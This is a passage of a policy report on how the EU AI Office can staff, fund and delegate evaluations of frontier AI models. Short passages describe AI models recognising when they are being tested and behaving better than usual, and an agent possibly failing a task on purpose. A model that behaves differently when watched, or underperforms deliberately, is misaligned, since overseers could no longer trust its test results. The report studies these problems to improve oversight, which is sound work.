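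The companies might also dispute the Office's right to ask about incidents during tests, which the Act generally exempts. A Commission official has said the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Nobody has yet tested that reading in court.

Punto Informatico calls the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen told ECO they are the usual first step, after which the Commission can open one. The Office does not seem to have announced a formal evaluation by late November. The procedure for one has existed since 10 August, when the July regulation came into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell urge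 the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They complain that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

### Why each evaluation takes more work

Virkkunen told TVN24 that advanced models have become harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time. This is partly because the tasks have become longer. A few years ago, evaluators could learn a lot by asking a model a thousand exam questions. Now they also need to know whether an agent can spend days breaking into a network, and to test this, someone has to build the network.

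To interpret a model's results on a task, evaluators want to know how long the task takes a skilled person. Measuring this is slow. For *HCAST* (2025), Rein and colleagues at METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, collected 563 human attempts at 189 tasks, which took more than 1,500 hours in total. If evaluators wanted 20 tasks that each take a working week, and had three people attempt each one, they would need 2,400 hours of human work. They could estimate the human times instead, but that would make any claim about the model's abilities less certain.

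Running the model is also becoming a serious expense. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Because a regulator has to test the newest models, it benefits less from this than a company satisfied with last year's performance. They also point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

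Testing costs could grow quickly. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the model attempts each five times, and each attempt costs $20, for a total of $10,000. If the tasks become ten times as long and the cost rises in proportion, the test costs $100,000. Running four such tests on each of 15 models a year would cost $6 million. An evaluator could save money by making fewer attempts, but then it would be back to drawing conclusions from 20 failures. It would be better to make a few cheap attempts at every task and spend the rest on tasks where the model comes close to succeeding.

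Models may also notice that they are in a test and behave better than usual. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for humans. A regulator can therefore no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it, although the result doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

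The Commission can use its power to switch off a developer's logging to keep the company from seeing a test, but the model still receives every word and may recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators therefore have to make the test more realistic, with plausible files, believable colleagues and no obvious puzzle to solve. They can also compare how the model behaves when the setting looks artificial and when it looks real. Both take skilled people a good deal of time.

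Realistic tests of dangerous abilities need a secure place to run. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen's list of organisations whose agents had caused incidents included independent evaluators as well as developers. A badly isolated test by the AI Office could also cause an incident, and the Office would find it very hard to explain an attack on a hospital by its own agent. The Office also has to protect whatever the developer hands over. According to The Decoder, journalists asked in the spring how the Commission would secure access to a powerful model, and its spokesperson gave no details.

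The Office could run tests on the developer's computers, which would avoid moving the model's weights. But it would then depend on the developer's security and would have to make sure that nobody at the company was watching the tests. This is probably still the better choice for occasional tests, because the Office's own secure facility would need specialist staff even when no tests were running.

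### What automation saves

AISI has done a lot to reduce the routine work of evaluations. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free software framework. An evaluator specifies a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model works on them, and a method for scoring the result. Inspect then runs the test on one or more models, keeps agents inside isolated environments called sandboxes, and records everything they do.

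A common framework saves work mainly by letting a team reuse tests. The team can run last year's test on this year's model after fairly small changes, where it might otherwise have to write new code each time a developer changes how its model connects to other software. It can also borrow tests that other organisations have written. A regulator could also ask developers to deliver their own tests in a common format, which would make them much easier to repeat.

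AISI does not seem to have published a measurement of the staff hours Inspect saves. The staffing example for the AI Office gives a rough idea of the possible savings. It assumed 60 person-weeks for a full evaluation, including 40 for testing. If automation halved the testing time, 15 evaluations a year would need 300 fewer person-weeks, equal to the work of about seven people. The rest of the work, such as writing the report, would hardly change.

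Evaluators also use language models to read and score the results. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that writes and scores tests of a model's behaviour. When the company compared Bloom's scores with human scores on 40 records, the best judging model had a rank correlation of 0.86 and the next best 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). That is good enough for deciding which records a person should read first, but it is a weak basis for ordering a company to withdraw a model, especially if the judging model comes from the same company as the model being tested.

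People still have to decide what to test for, judge whether a scenario is realistic, and find out why a model failed. An agent that gives up after two minutes may lack the ability, have a broken tool, or be avoiding the task on purpose, and the score is the same in all three cases. Automation increases some of this work, because running more tests produces more strange results to explain.

### Where outside help can come from

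The Office's closest outside experts are on its scientific panel. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on evaluation methods, and the Commission pays them for tasks that the Office requests. They must be independent of all AI developers.

The panel suits short, difficult questions, such as whether a test design is sound. Virkkunen convened it on 9 October to discuss the recent incidents, according to Punto Informatico. It is less suited to weeks of hands-on testing because its members have other jobs. If the panel issues a qualified alert, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. That is enough time to read the alert and question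 the developer, but not to carry out a full evaluation.

For longer work, the Office has hired contractors. Its tender has six lots, as the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* sets out:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks
- software and cloud support for evaluating AI agents

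For each of the five risks, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how harm could occur and what results should cause concern. They build tests that only the Commission can use, and they brief it on new developments. The Office can also order more complex work as needed, such as an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

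The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9.08 million in spring 2025. By July the estimate had risen to €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

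A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, won that last lot and will work with the Office for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026)). If all six lots run that long, the Office is spending about €3.1 million a year. At an assumed €150,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for about 20 people, half the number in the safety unit. The real number is probably lower because some of the money goes on software and computing.

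Hiring contractors was slow. The July 2025 notice gave bidders until 25 August, and FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026. Now that the contracts exist, the Office can order a test much faster. A separate tender for each model would take too long, since several new versions could appear before the contractor started work.

The pool of suitable contractors is small, and the same organisations often appear in more than one role. FAR.AI will also do adversarial testing for the manipulation lot. SecureBio (2026), another member of FAR.AI's consortium, already builds biological evaluations for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A third member, SaferAI, employs Chloé Touzet, who has publicly advised the Office on how to use its staff. None of this is improper, but a regulator should know when an outside commentator is also a contractor. Governments that rely on the same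 few evaluators may also share the same blind spots.

Ties to developers are more serious. When the Commission appoints an expert for a formal evaluation, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with that developer or others over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. The rule doesn't automatically exclude anyone, which is probably wise, since a strict ban would remove many of the people who have tested a frontier model. The Office could instead assign an evaluator with past ties to one company only to models from its competitors, though a competitor might object too.

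Joint tests with other governments' institutes are another way to share the work. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their findings the following month. The EU belongs to an international network of such bodies, and Christoph lists the other members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Two teams can divide up the risks to test and check each other's results. However, an institute tests by agreement with the developer. If the developer shared the model in confidence, the institute may be unable to pass its results to the Office, and the Office may be unable to use them in a case.

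Developers can also pay for evaluations themselves, which costs the regulator almost nothing and can happen before release. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason not to upset that developer. The developer also controls how much time the evaluator has and what it may publish. In June 2026 the AI Office invited specialists to a workshop on how independent and qualified such evaluators should be (European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026)). The Office could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluator from an approved list and requiring the developer to send it every report.

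Embedded evaluators would work inside the company they evaluate. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who see a model during training could notice problems months before a regulator receives a report. They could also see how staff react to a bad test result, which no outside test can reveal.

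The independence of evaluators placed inside AI companies depends on who selects, pays and can dismiss them. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the regulator. Evaluators who need the company's permission to speak to the AI Office would be more like consultants. Evaluators who share an office with a development team may also gradually adopt its view of what is normal, and regular rotation would help reduce that risk.

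| Source of help | Access to the model | Independence from the developer | Cost to the regulator | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | What the Commission demands | High | Fees for each task | Quick to appoint, but members have other jobs |
| Contractors | What the Commission demands | Varies with past and present clients | About €3 million a year at present | Slow to hire, then fairly quick |
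| Joint tests with institutes | What the developer has agreed to | High, but access depends on goodwill | Staff time | Quick if the institute already has access |
| Audits paid for by developers | What the developer grants | Low unless the regulator picks the auditor | Time to check the report | Quick, often before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the deepest | Depends on who employs them | Probably low | Potentially immediate |

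Developer-paid audits and embedded evaluators are the cheapest and fastest sources of outside help, but they also most need checking. A regulator short of staff will be tempted to rely on them for the models it has no time to examine itself.

### How delegation failed at Boeing

Aviation regulators have relied on company staff for decades. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. The FAA can't check every part itself, so the law lets it delegate checks to qualified people at the manufacturer. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees belonged to a unit that did this work for the FAA, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45.

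Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA's Boeing office didn't know enough about the flight-control software MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had changed the software during development to work at lower speeds and be able to move the tail about four times as far. Information about it reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another, so it was hard for anyone to see what the whole system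 could do.

The US House transport committee was harsher in its final report of September 2020. It found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, although some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of it. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

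An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was effective and appropriate, and recommended improving it. Without delegation, the FAA would also need a far larger staff. Congress kept delegation in its reform of December 2020, but required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also limited the FAA's freedom to delegate decisions about critical features before the agency had checked the assumptions behind them.

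The comparison with AI is imperfect because an aircraft needs approval before it flies, while a developer can release a model in the EU without the AI Office's permission. The FAA also had detailed safety standards and decades of accident records, and the AI Office has neither. Both differences make the AI Office more dependent on what companies tell it. But Boeing's late changes to MCAS have a close parallel in AI, because a developer can give a model new tools or more freedom to act after the evaluators have finished.

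### What the Office has to keep in house

The FAA's main weakness was that it had delegated the work without keeping enough knowledge to notice when the work was poor. To avoid this, the AI Office needs staff who could carry out an evaluation themselves, even if they usually leave it to others. Eight people, two for each of the four main threats, would keep the Office from losing all its expertise on a threat when one person leaves. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* names Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as the Office's lead scientific adviser. He can help these staff choose methods but can't replace them.

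These people should decide what each evaluation must establish and what result would count as too dangerous. A contractor can advise them, as the current contracts provide. But if an outside firm sets the pass mark, writes the test and runs it, the regulator can only accept or reject the firm's conclusion. The Office should also own the secret tests so that it can reuse them after a contract ends.

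The Office also has to repeat part of the work. If contractors did all the testing for 15 evaluations, at 40 person-weeks each, it would take 600 person-weeks. Repeating a randomly chosen tenth of that would take 60 person-weeks, or about one and a half full-time staff. Nobody outside the Office would know which tenth it had chosen, so contractors would have a reason to do all the testing carefully. Staff should also read some of the raw records, because a summary can leave out the one attempt that went badly wrong.

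The regulator should assign one person to each leading developer to follow its models over time and keep a list of what has changed since the last evaluation. That person would receive the desk reviews, incident reports and contractors' findings together, and could notice inconsistencies between them. This would be fairly cheap, requiring perhaps five or six posts, and would directly address the kind of fragmented information that kept the FAA from understanding MCAS.

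AISI, which has far more technical staff than the AI Office, still pays outsiders to check its methods. Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* records bids of about £64,000 for one such review. The AI Office could afford a similar check every year or two. It would still have to decide whether a test result justifies restricting a model, because the Commission itself has to defend that decision in court.

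## Recruiting, keeping and paying for expert staff

Even if contractors do most of the testing, the AI Office needs its own staff who can tell good testing from bad. It has to compete for them with AISI, universities and the companies it supervises, while following staff rules that the EU wrote for ordinary officials.

### The skills a regulator needs

In summer 2026 the European Commission advertised about 40 contract posts in the AI Office's two enforcement units. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four kinds of recruit: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists are the most varied group, including machine-learning engineers, software engineers, social scientists, auditors, and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

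These people do different jobs. A machine-learning engineer builds and runs the tests and works out why a model failed. A biologist knows which answers would help someone make a weapon and which are already in textbooks. Security staff protect the model's weights and keep the tests isolated. Lawyers turn the results into a decision that the Commission can defend in court. Operations specialists track what each developer has promised and point out missed deadlines and contradictions.

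Regulators also need people who can translate between technical and legal staff. Suppose an engineer reports that a model completed a cyberattack in 3 of 50 attempts, but only with a particular set of tools. A lawyer wants to know whether this is a "serious and substantiated concern", the condition for ordering measures against a systemic risk. They need a colleague who understands both what the result means and what the law requires. The Commission plans to put technical and legal staff in the same case teams, and wants technology specialists who can explain complex ideas in clear language.

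The Commission doesn't seem to have published its vacancies by skill, so any ranking of shortages is partly guesswork. Lawyers are probably the easiest to find. *Make a difference* (2026), the European Commission's notice for one legal post in the Office, requires two or three years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, and Brussels has many lawyers with that background. Cybersecurity also seems fairly well covered, since Virkkunen named it as the main technical background in the safety unit.

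Few organisations train or test frontier models, so people who have done this work are much scarcer. The scarcest are probably those who also know biology, chemistry or nuclear technology well enough to design a test of dangerous knowledge.

### Why hiring takes so long

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job postings in 2025, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

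The pay scale is also rigid. Most of the new posts are in "function group IV", the highest group of contract staff. *Contract Agents FG IV salary*, an unofficial guide from euemployment.eu, puts basic pay in this group at €4,449 to €9,335 a month, or about €53,000 to €112,000 a year. Staff who move from another country usually get an expatriation allowance, and they pay a fairly low EU tax instead of national income tax. But Commission-wide rules tie a recruit's starting pay to past experience, so a manager can't simply raise the offer when a good candidate has a better one elsewhere.

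The procedure then takes months. In the 2026 round, it has roughly these steps:

1. By 8 September, candidates fill in a form and register in the EU's general recruitment database.
2. When a post becomes available, officials search the forms for the best matches.
3. Candidates who haven't already passed the EU's multiple-choice test for contract staff take it.
4. The unit interviews those it is interested in.
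5. The Commission checks the successful candidate's documents, arranges a medical examination and sets the pay grade.
6. The recruit starts a one-year contract, with a nine-month probation period.

Even a candidate who does well at every step may not get a job, because the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited.

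Candidates must also be citizens of an EU country and speak two official EU languages. This excludes most British, American, Indian and Chinese specialists, including those who already live in Europe.

National balance within the EU is a less formal constraint. Transformer reported in 2025 that pressure to represent all 27 member states had slowed hiring, though András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, thought this was an implicit political wish rather than a rule. The Commission's notice for the legal post supports his view. In it, the Commission encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but says it will select on merit and reserve no posts. Informal pressure may remain, since a notice wouldn't mention it.

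The location narrows the pool of candidates further. Siddhi Pal of Interface told Transformer that sought-after European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in hubs such as London, Paris and Amsterdam.

These requirements multiply. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world could lead an evaluation of a frontier model, that a fifth of them are EU citizens, that a quarter of those would live in Brussels, and that half of the remainder would accept the pay:

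1,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 25

The figures are invented, but they show why advertising more widely may not help much. Without the citizenship rule, the same calculation gives 125 people.

The last obstacle is the length of the contract. It runs for one year at first, and probation ends only three months before that year is up. The Commission can extend the contract up to a total of six years, after which the employee has to leave or find another kind of post. Someone with a permanent job and a family may hesitate to move to Brussels on these terms.

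Some of the problems that Transformer described have since eased. The safety unit now has a permanent head, and the Office has a lead scientific adviser. The Office has attracted strong technical staff, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. However, the 2026 round adds posts while keeping the same pay scale, citizenship rule and type of contract, which were the main reasons the Office found it hard to fill the earlier ones.

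### What AISI does differently

AISI can pay more than ordinary civil service rates. In job adverts from 2025, it offered technical staff an allowance on top of basic civil service pay, which took the total to about £145,000 for the most senior. That is still far below what the companies pay, but closer to what a good researcher could earn at a university or a non-profit, so researchers who would otherwise work there give up less by joining. The pay gap between AISI and the AI Office is probably narrower after tax than before.

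AISI is also open to far more people. It tells applicants that it can employ nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a start-up, without much of the usual bureaucracy. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Having well-known researchers on staff makes it easier to recruit others who want to work with them.

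Computing power also matters for recruiting and keeping researchers, who soon fall behind if they can't run experiments. AISI has advertised priority access to the UK's public supercomputers. The AI Office can demand access to developers' models for its evaluations, which few other employers can offer, but access for a legal case doesn't let staff pursue their own research questions or publish what they find.

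It is hard to say which of these differences has mattered most. London already had a large AI industry when AISI began hiring in 2023, and AISI had strong political support and no law to enforce. Copying AISI's pay alone might not give Brussels the same results. Still, at least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer, so the two are competing for some of the same people.

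### Which remedies could work

Paying a few specialists more would be fairly cheap. An extra €100,000 a year for each of 20 people would cost €2 million a year, less than the €3.1 million or so the Office spends annually on outside evaluators. The extra pay wouldn't attract people whose main concern is money, but it could attract those who want to do public work and can't accept a very large pay cut. The difficulty is mainly legal and political. EU law sets the pay scales, and officials in other fields where experts are scarce would ask for the same increase.

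The Commission could hire non-EU citizens under the EU's existing staff rules, which let it waive the citizenship requirement in individual cases, but doing so can be controversial. In July 2023 it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist at Yale, as its chief competition economist. French politicians, including President Macron, objected to her nationality, and others objected to her past consulting for large technology companies. She withdrew about a week later. An exception for a junior engineer would attract less attention than one for a senior post, so technical specialists are a sensible place to start.

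The Commission can also hire temporary agents, whom it uses for highly specialised tasks, among others. The 2026 posts, however, are legally for "auxiliary tasks", a term that poorly describes testing the world's most capable AI models. Better contracts would help retain staff even if pay stayed the same.

Retention deserves as much attention as recruitment. If a post stays empty for *h* years after someone leaves, a new recruit needs *l* years to become useful and then leaves after a total of *T* years, the share of the time for which the post produces useful work is:

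(T − l) ÷ (T + h)

If a post takes nine months to fill and six months to learn, and people stay three years, a fully trained person is in the post 67% of the time. An office with 40 such posts therefore gets the work of about 27 people. Cutting the hiring time to four months would raise this to 30, and keeping people for five years would then raise it to 34, a total gain of about seven staff. The Office could start by telling good recruits, well before their first year ends, that it will renew their contracts and for how long.

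Secondments get around some of the hiring rules. A national authority lends an expert to the Commission, usually for a few years, and keeps paying the salary. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will supervise banks with joint teams that include staff from national authorities, as Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) describes. For AI, this works better for lawyers and cybersecurity experts than for frontier-model specialists, because national authorities have few such specialists to lend. Secondments from developers would be faster, but an evaluator who expects to return to a company in a year can hardly judge it or its competitors freely.

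Fellowships let researchers join for a year or so without giving up their careers. They suit a defined project, such as designing a better biology test. A fellow on a one-year term who spends three months learning the procedures and two looking for the next job has seven months left for the work, so fellowships are a poor way to staff a long investigation. There seems to be little evidence on how many fellows later stay in government, but the Office could easily record this number if it ran such a scheme.

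Regulators can also train existing officials. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, trains new examiners for three or four years before they can lead an examination. Training of that length would take up at least half of a six-year contract, so it makes sense mainly for permanent staff. A lawyer or economist could learn to read a model report critically in perhaps a few months, but running a test on an autonomous agent takes years of technical experience that a course won't replace.

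The head of the safety unit, Matthieu Delescluse, is a generalist in a technical field. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but had worked on telecoms policy and EU technology funding, not AI safety. A manager who knows how to get a decision through the Commission can be more useful than another engineer, provided he has experts he trusts close by.

Regulators can also share teams. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, discuss "competence centres" that would bring together lawyers, computer scientists and other experts inside an existing national authority for particular cases. They expect the centres to combine AI and industry knowledge, but acknowledge that technical posts could be hard to fill. Their proposal comes from reasoning about institutions, not from a trial.

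The Commission now has a good case for sharing specialists between its own teams. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so two teams supervise OpenAI for related risks. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, wants them to connect their risk assessments and use a common list of risks. That would save specialists' time and spare OpenAI from answering similar questions twice. But it wouldn't add any specialists, and both teams may need the same person in the same week.

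### Moving between developers and government

The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. A former employee may know which internal records to ask for and which reassuring answers to doubt, but may also have friends at the company, hold its shares or hope to go back.

Shares in a former employer can give an evaluator a larger financial stake in a case than their salary. Suppose an evaluator earns €100,000 a year and owns €2 million of stock in a former employer. If an order from the Commission reduced the company's value by 5%, the evaluator would lose €100,000, a full year's pay. Selling the shares would solve the problem, but people who hold shares in private companies often can't sell them whenever they like. Evaluators who can't sell should stay away from cases about that company and probably from cases about its closest competitors.

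The hope of a future job is harder to deal with because nobody has to declare it. Research on other agencies gives mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, had on the whole been tougher in their cases if they later joined law firms that defend companies against it, perhaps because a strong record made them more attractive to employers.

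The difference may lie in the kind of work. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people check, while a lawyer's skill in a large case is publicly visible. Model evaluation resembles both, because a published evaluation can build a reputation, but an evaluator can also quietly decide not to follow up a strange result. That risk alone makes it sensible to have a second person read the raw records.

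The pool of candidates is already tiny. Some critics would prefer to ban recruitment from AI companies altogether, or to bar former regulators from joining one for several years, but either ban would shrink the pool further. If 15 of the 25 candidates in the earlier example had worked for a developer in the past two years, a two-year ban would leave 10. A ban on hiring directly from developers would also have kept Möller out of the AI Office. A long ban on leaving for a company could be even worse, because a young engineer on a one-year contract would be giving up the most likely next job.

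Narrower rules can deal with most of the risk. The Commission says only that the new posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Under the EU's staff rules, former officials must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job or attach conditions to it. The Office could also bar staff from working on a former employer's models for their first two years, and require anyone who starts talking to a developer about a job to stop working on that developer's cases immediately.

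A paid six-month break before joining a developer would be fair for departing evaluators who know the Office's secret tests. At a salary of €100,000 a year, the break would cost €50,000 per person, and the Office could replace its most sensitive tests in that time.

### How the budgets compare

AISI started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites. The US institute began with much less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024.

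The British government has since added to its commitment, pledging £240 million for AISI in the 2025 Spending Review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On 24 October 2026 it announced a further £120 million as part of that autumn's Budget package (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Neither figure comes with a time period. If both covered three years, they would total £120 million a year.

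As with staff numbers, the comparison is rough, because AISI also pays for research elsewhere and the Office also promotes AI. Neither seems to publish what it spends on examining models.

The British announcement followed months of incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in the programming language PHP. Incidents help persuade a finance ministry to provide funding, but funding that follows a crisis comes too late to hire staff who might have foreseen it.

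In the same package, Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. The lab isn't a regulator, but if the AI Office accepted a similar gift, its testing would depend on companies it may have to fine. The Office should pay for what it uses, or demand free access under its legal powers.

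### Letting the money follow the work

The EU currently funds the AI Office from its ordinary budget. A seven-year plan limits spending in each area, and lawmakers agree a detailed budget within those limits every year. The current plan ends in 2027, and member states and the European Parliament are now negotiating the plan for 2028–2034.

A seven-year budget lets the Office promise people stable jobs, but it can also lock in a bad estimate for that long. In an open letter about funding for AI companies and research, European entrepreneurs and scientists warned that whatever they fail to secure now won't exist before 2035 (IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026)). That overstates the risk, because the EU can move money between programmes and has revised a long-term budget before. Still, a small office would find it much easier to get a reserve into the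 plan now than to ask for one in 2030.

**Fees on developers**

Supervised companies could pay part of the cost. Very large platforms and search engines already do so under the Digital Services Act. Bruegel explains that their yearly fee depends on how many EU users they have and can't exceed 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act requires no such fee from developers of general-purpose models.

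Copying the Digital Services Act fee would be a mistake, because that fee is capped at 0.05% of a company's annual profit. A company with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one with a loss would pay nothing. Several important AI developers have made large losses while training very capable models, so this cap would exempt companies that need a lot of supervision. User numbers are also a poor measure of the work involved, since a model with few users may need a long biological evaluation.

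The cost of supervision is a better basis. With the 40 new posts, the Office's two enforcement units would have about 111 people. If each person cost €150,000 a year, the units would cost about €20 million a year, including €3.1 million for contractors. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, so an equal share would be about €1.7 million each. That would be a negligible expense for the largest companies. For a small developer with one model of 10^25 FLOP, it would be more than a quarter of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of renting chips for the training run.

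The fee should therefore rise with the size of the case. But if the Office charged for each full evaluation, it would have a financial reason to do more of them, and developers would suspect this whenever it chose their model. It would be safer to charge developers one rate for all models near the frontier and a much lower rate for others, whether or not the Office evaluates them that year. According to Bruegel, AMLA's fees work similarly and reflect each bank's size and risk.

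A fee also needs a sound legal basis. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Digital Services Act fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set out its method for counting users. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct this.

**What happened with drug fees**

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known example of a regulator funded partly by fees. In the 1980s and early 1990s, new drugs often waited more than two years for a decision, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress allowed it to charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the FDA committed to deadlines. Within five years it had hired about 600 more people, and during the 1990s the median approval time for ordinary new drugs roughly halved.

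Carpenter and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, concluded that the larger staff explained the faster reviews and that the source of the money, fees or taxes, did not matter much. A regulator could therefore expect the same benefit from tax funding if lawmakers provided it as reliably. The main argument for fees is that lawmakers may not.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, tired reviewers working to a deadline may have overlooked problems.

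Critics also worry that the FDA has become dependent on the industry. Company fees now pay for well over half of its drug reviews, and the agency negotiates the terms with companies every five years before Congress renews the law. Companies can influence what the agency promises to do quickly, though they don't decide individual cases. As a partial safeguard, the FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a certain level.

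An AI fee would create somewhat different pressures. A drug company can't sell a new medicine without approval, so it pays the fee and wants a fast answer. An AI developer can release its model without the Office's permission and gets little in return for paying. Developers are therefore more likely to resist the fee, but the Office has less reason to hurry. To limit the Office's dependence on developers, the law could set the amount, the EU treasury could collect it, and the Office could receive its budget even when a developer refuses to pay.

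**A rule for growth**

Eight think tanks backed the target of 160 staff by 2030 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). A fixed target is easy to understand and campaign for, but nobody knows how many models the Office will have to examine in 2030 or how long each will take. A rule that links staff numbers to workload would adjust as those figures become known.

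Training compute would be a very bad basis for such a rule. In the staffing example, 23 people work on evaluations and reviews in 2026, and only models near the frontier get full evaluations. The table starts from those 23 people and applies four rules to Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

| Staff grow in line with | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growing fourfold a year | 23 | 92 | 368 |
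| The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 29 | 35 |
| Cases weighted by the work they need | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| The same, if full evaluations take 30% longer each year | 23 | 32 | 39 |

A model trained with four times the compute doesn't need four times as many evaluators. Much of the extra compute goes into a larger training run, and the regulator still has one file to open and one set of risks to test. The number of models is a better measure of staffing needs, but cases need to be weighted by the work they require, because a simple count gives equal weight to a desk review of 4 person-weeks and a full evaluation of 60.

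The bottom row shows why the rule has to account for difficulty. If the Office counted only weighted cases and kept the 2026 weights, it would have 25 people for work that needs 39. Evaluators' recorded hours will show how much the weights need to rise.

The FDA adjusts its drug fees each year to the expected workload, using forecasts of applications and records of how much time staff spend on each kind of work. The AI Office could do the same every autumn. Averaging over two years would stop one unusual quarter from causing a hiring rush, and limiting staff growth to perhaps 25% a year would give experienced staff enough time to train newcomers. Since any office can make its work look harder than it is, outside auditors should check a sample of the recorded hours.

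Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether the Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources. By then the 2028–2034 budget will have been in force for seven months. The Commission would do better to publish its first figures on cases and hours in early 2027, while the budget negotiators can still use them. Because the Commission is reviewing its own department, Parliament should also ask for the data behind its conclusion.

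### Whether enforcement needs an independent agency

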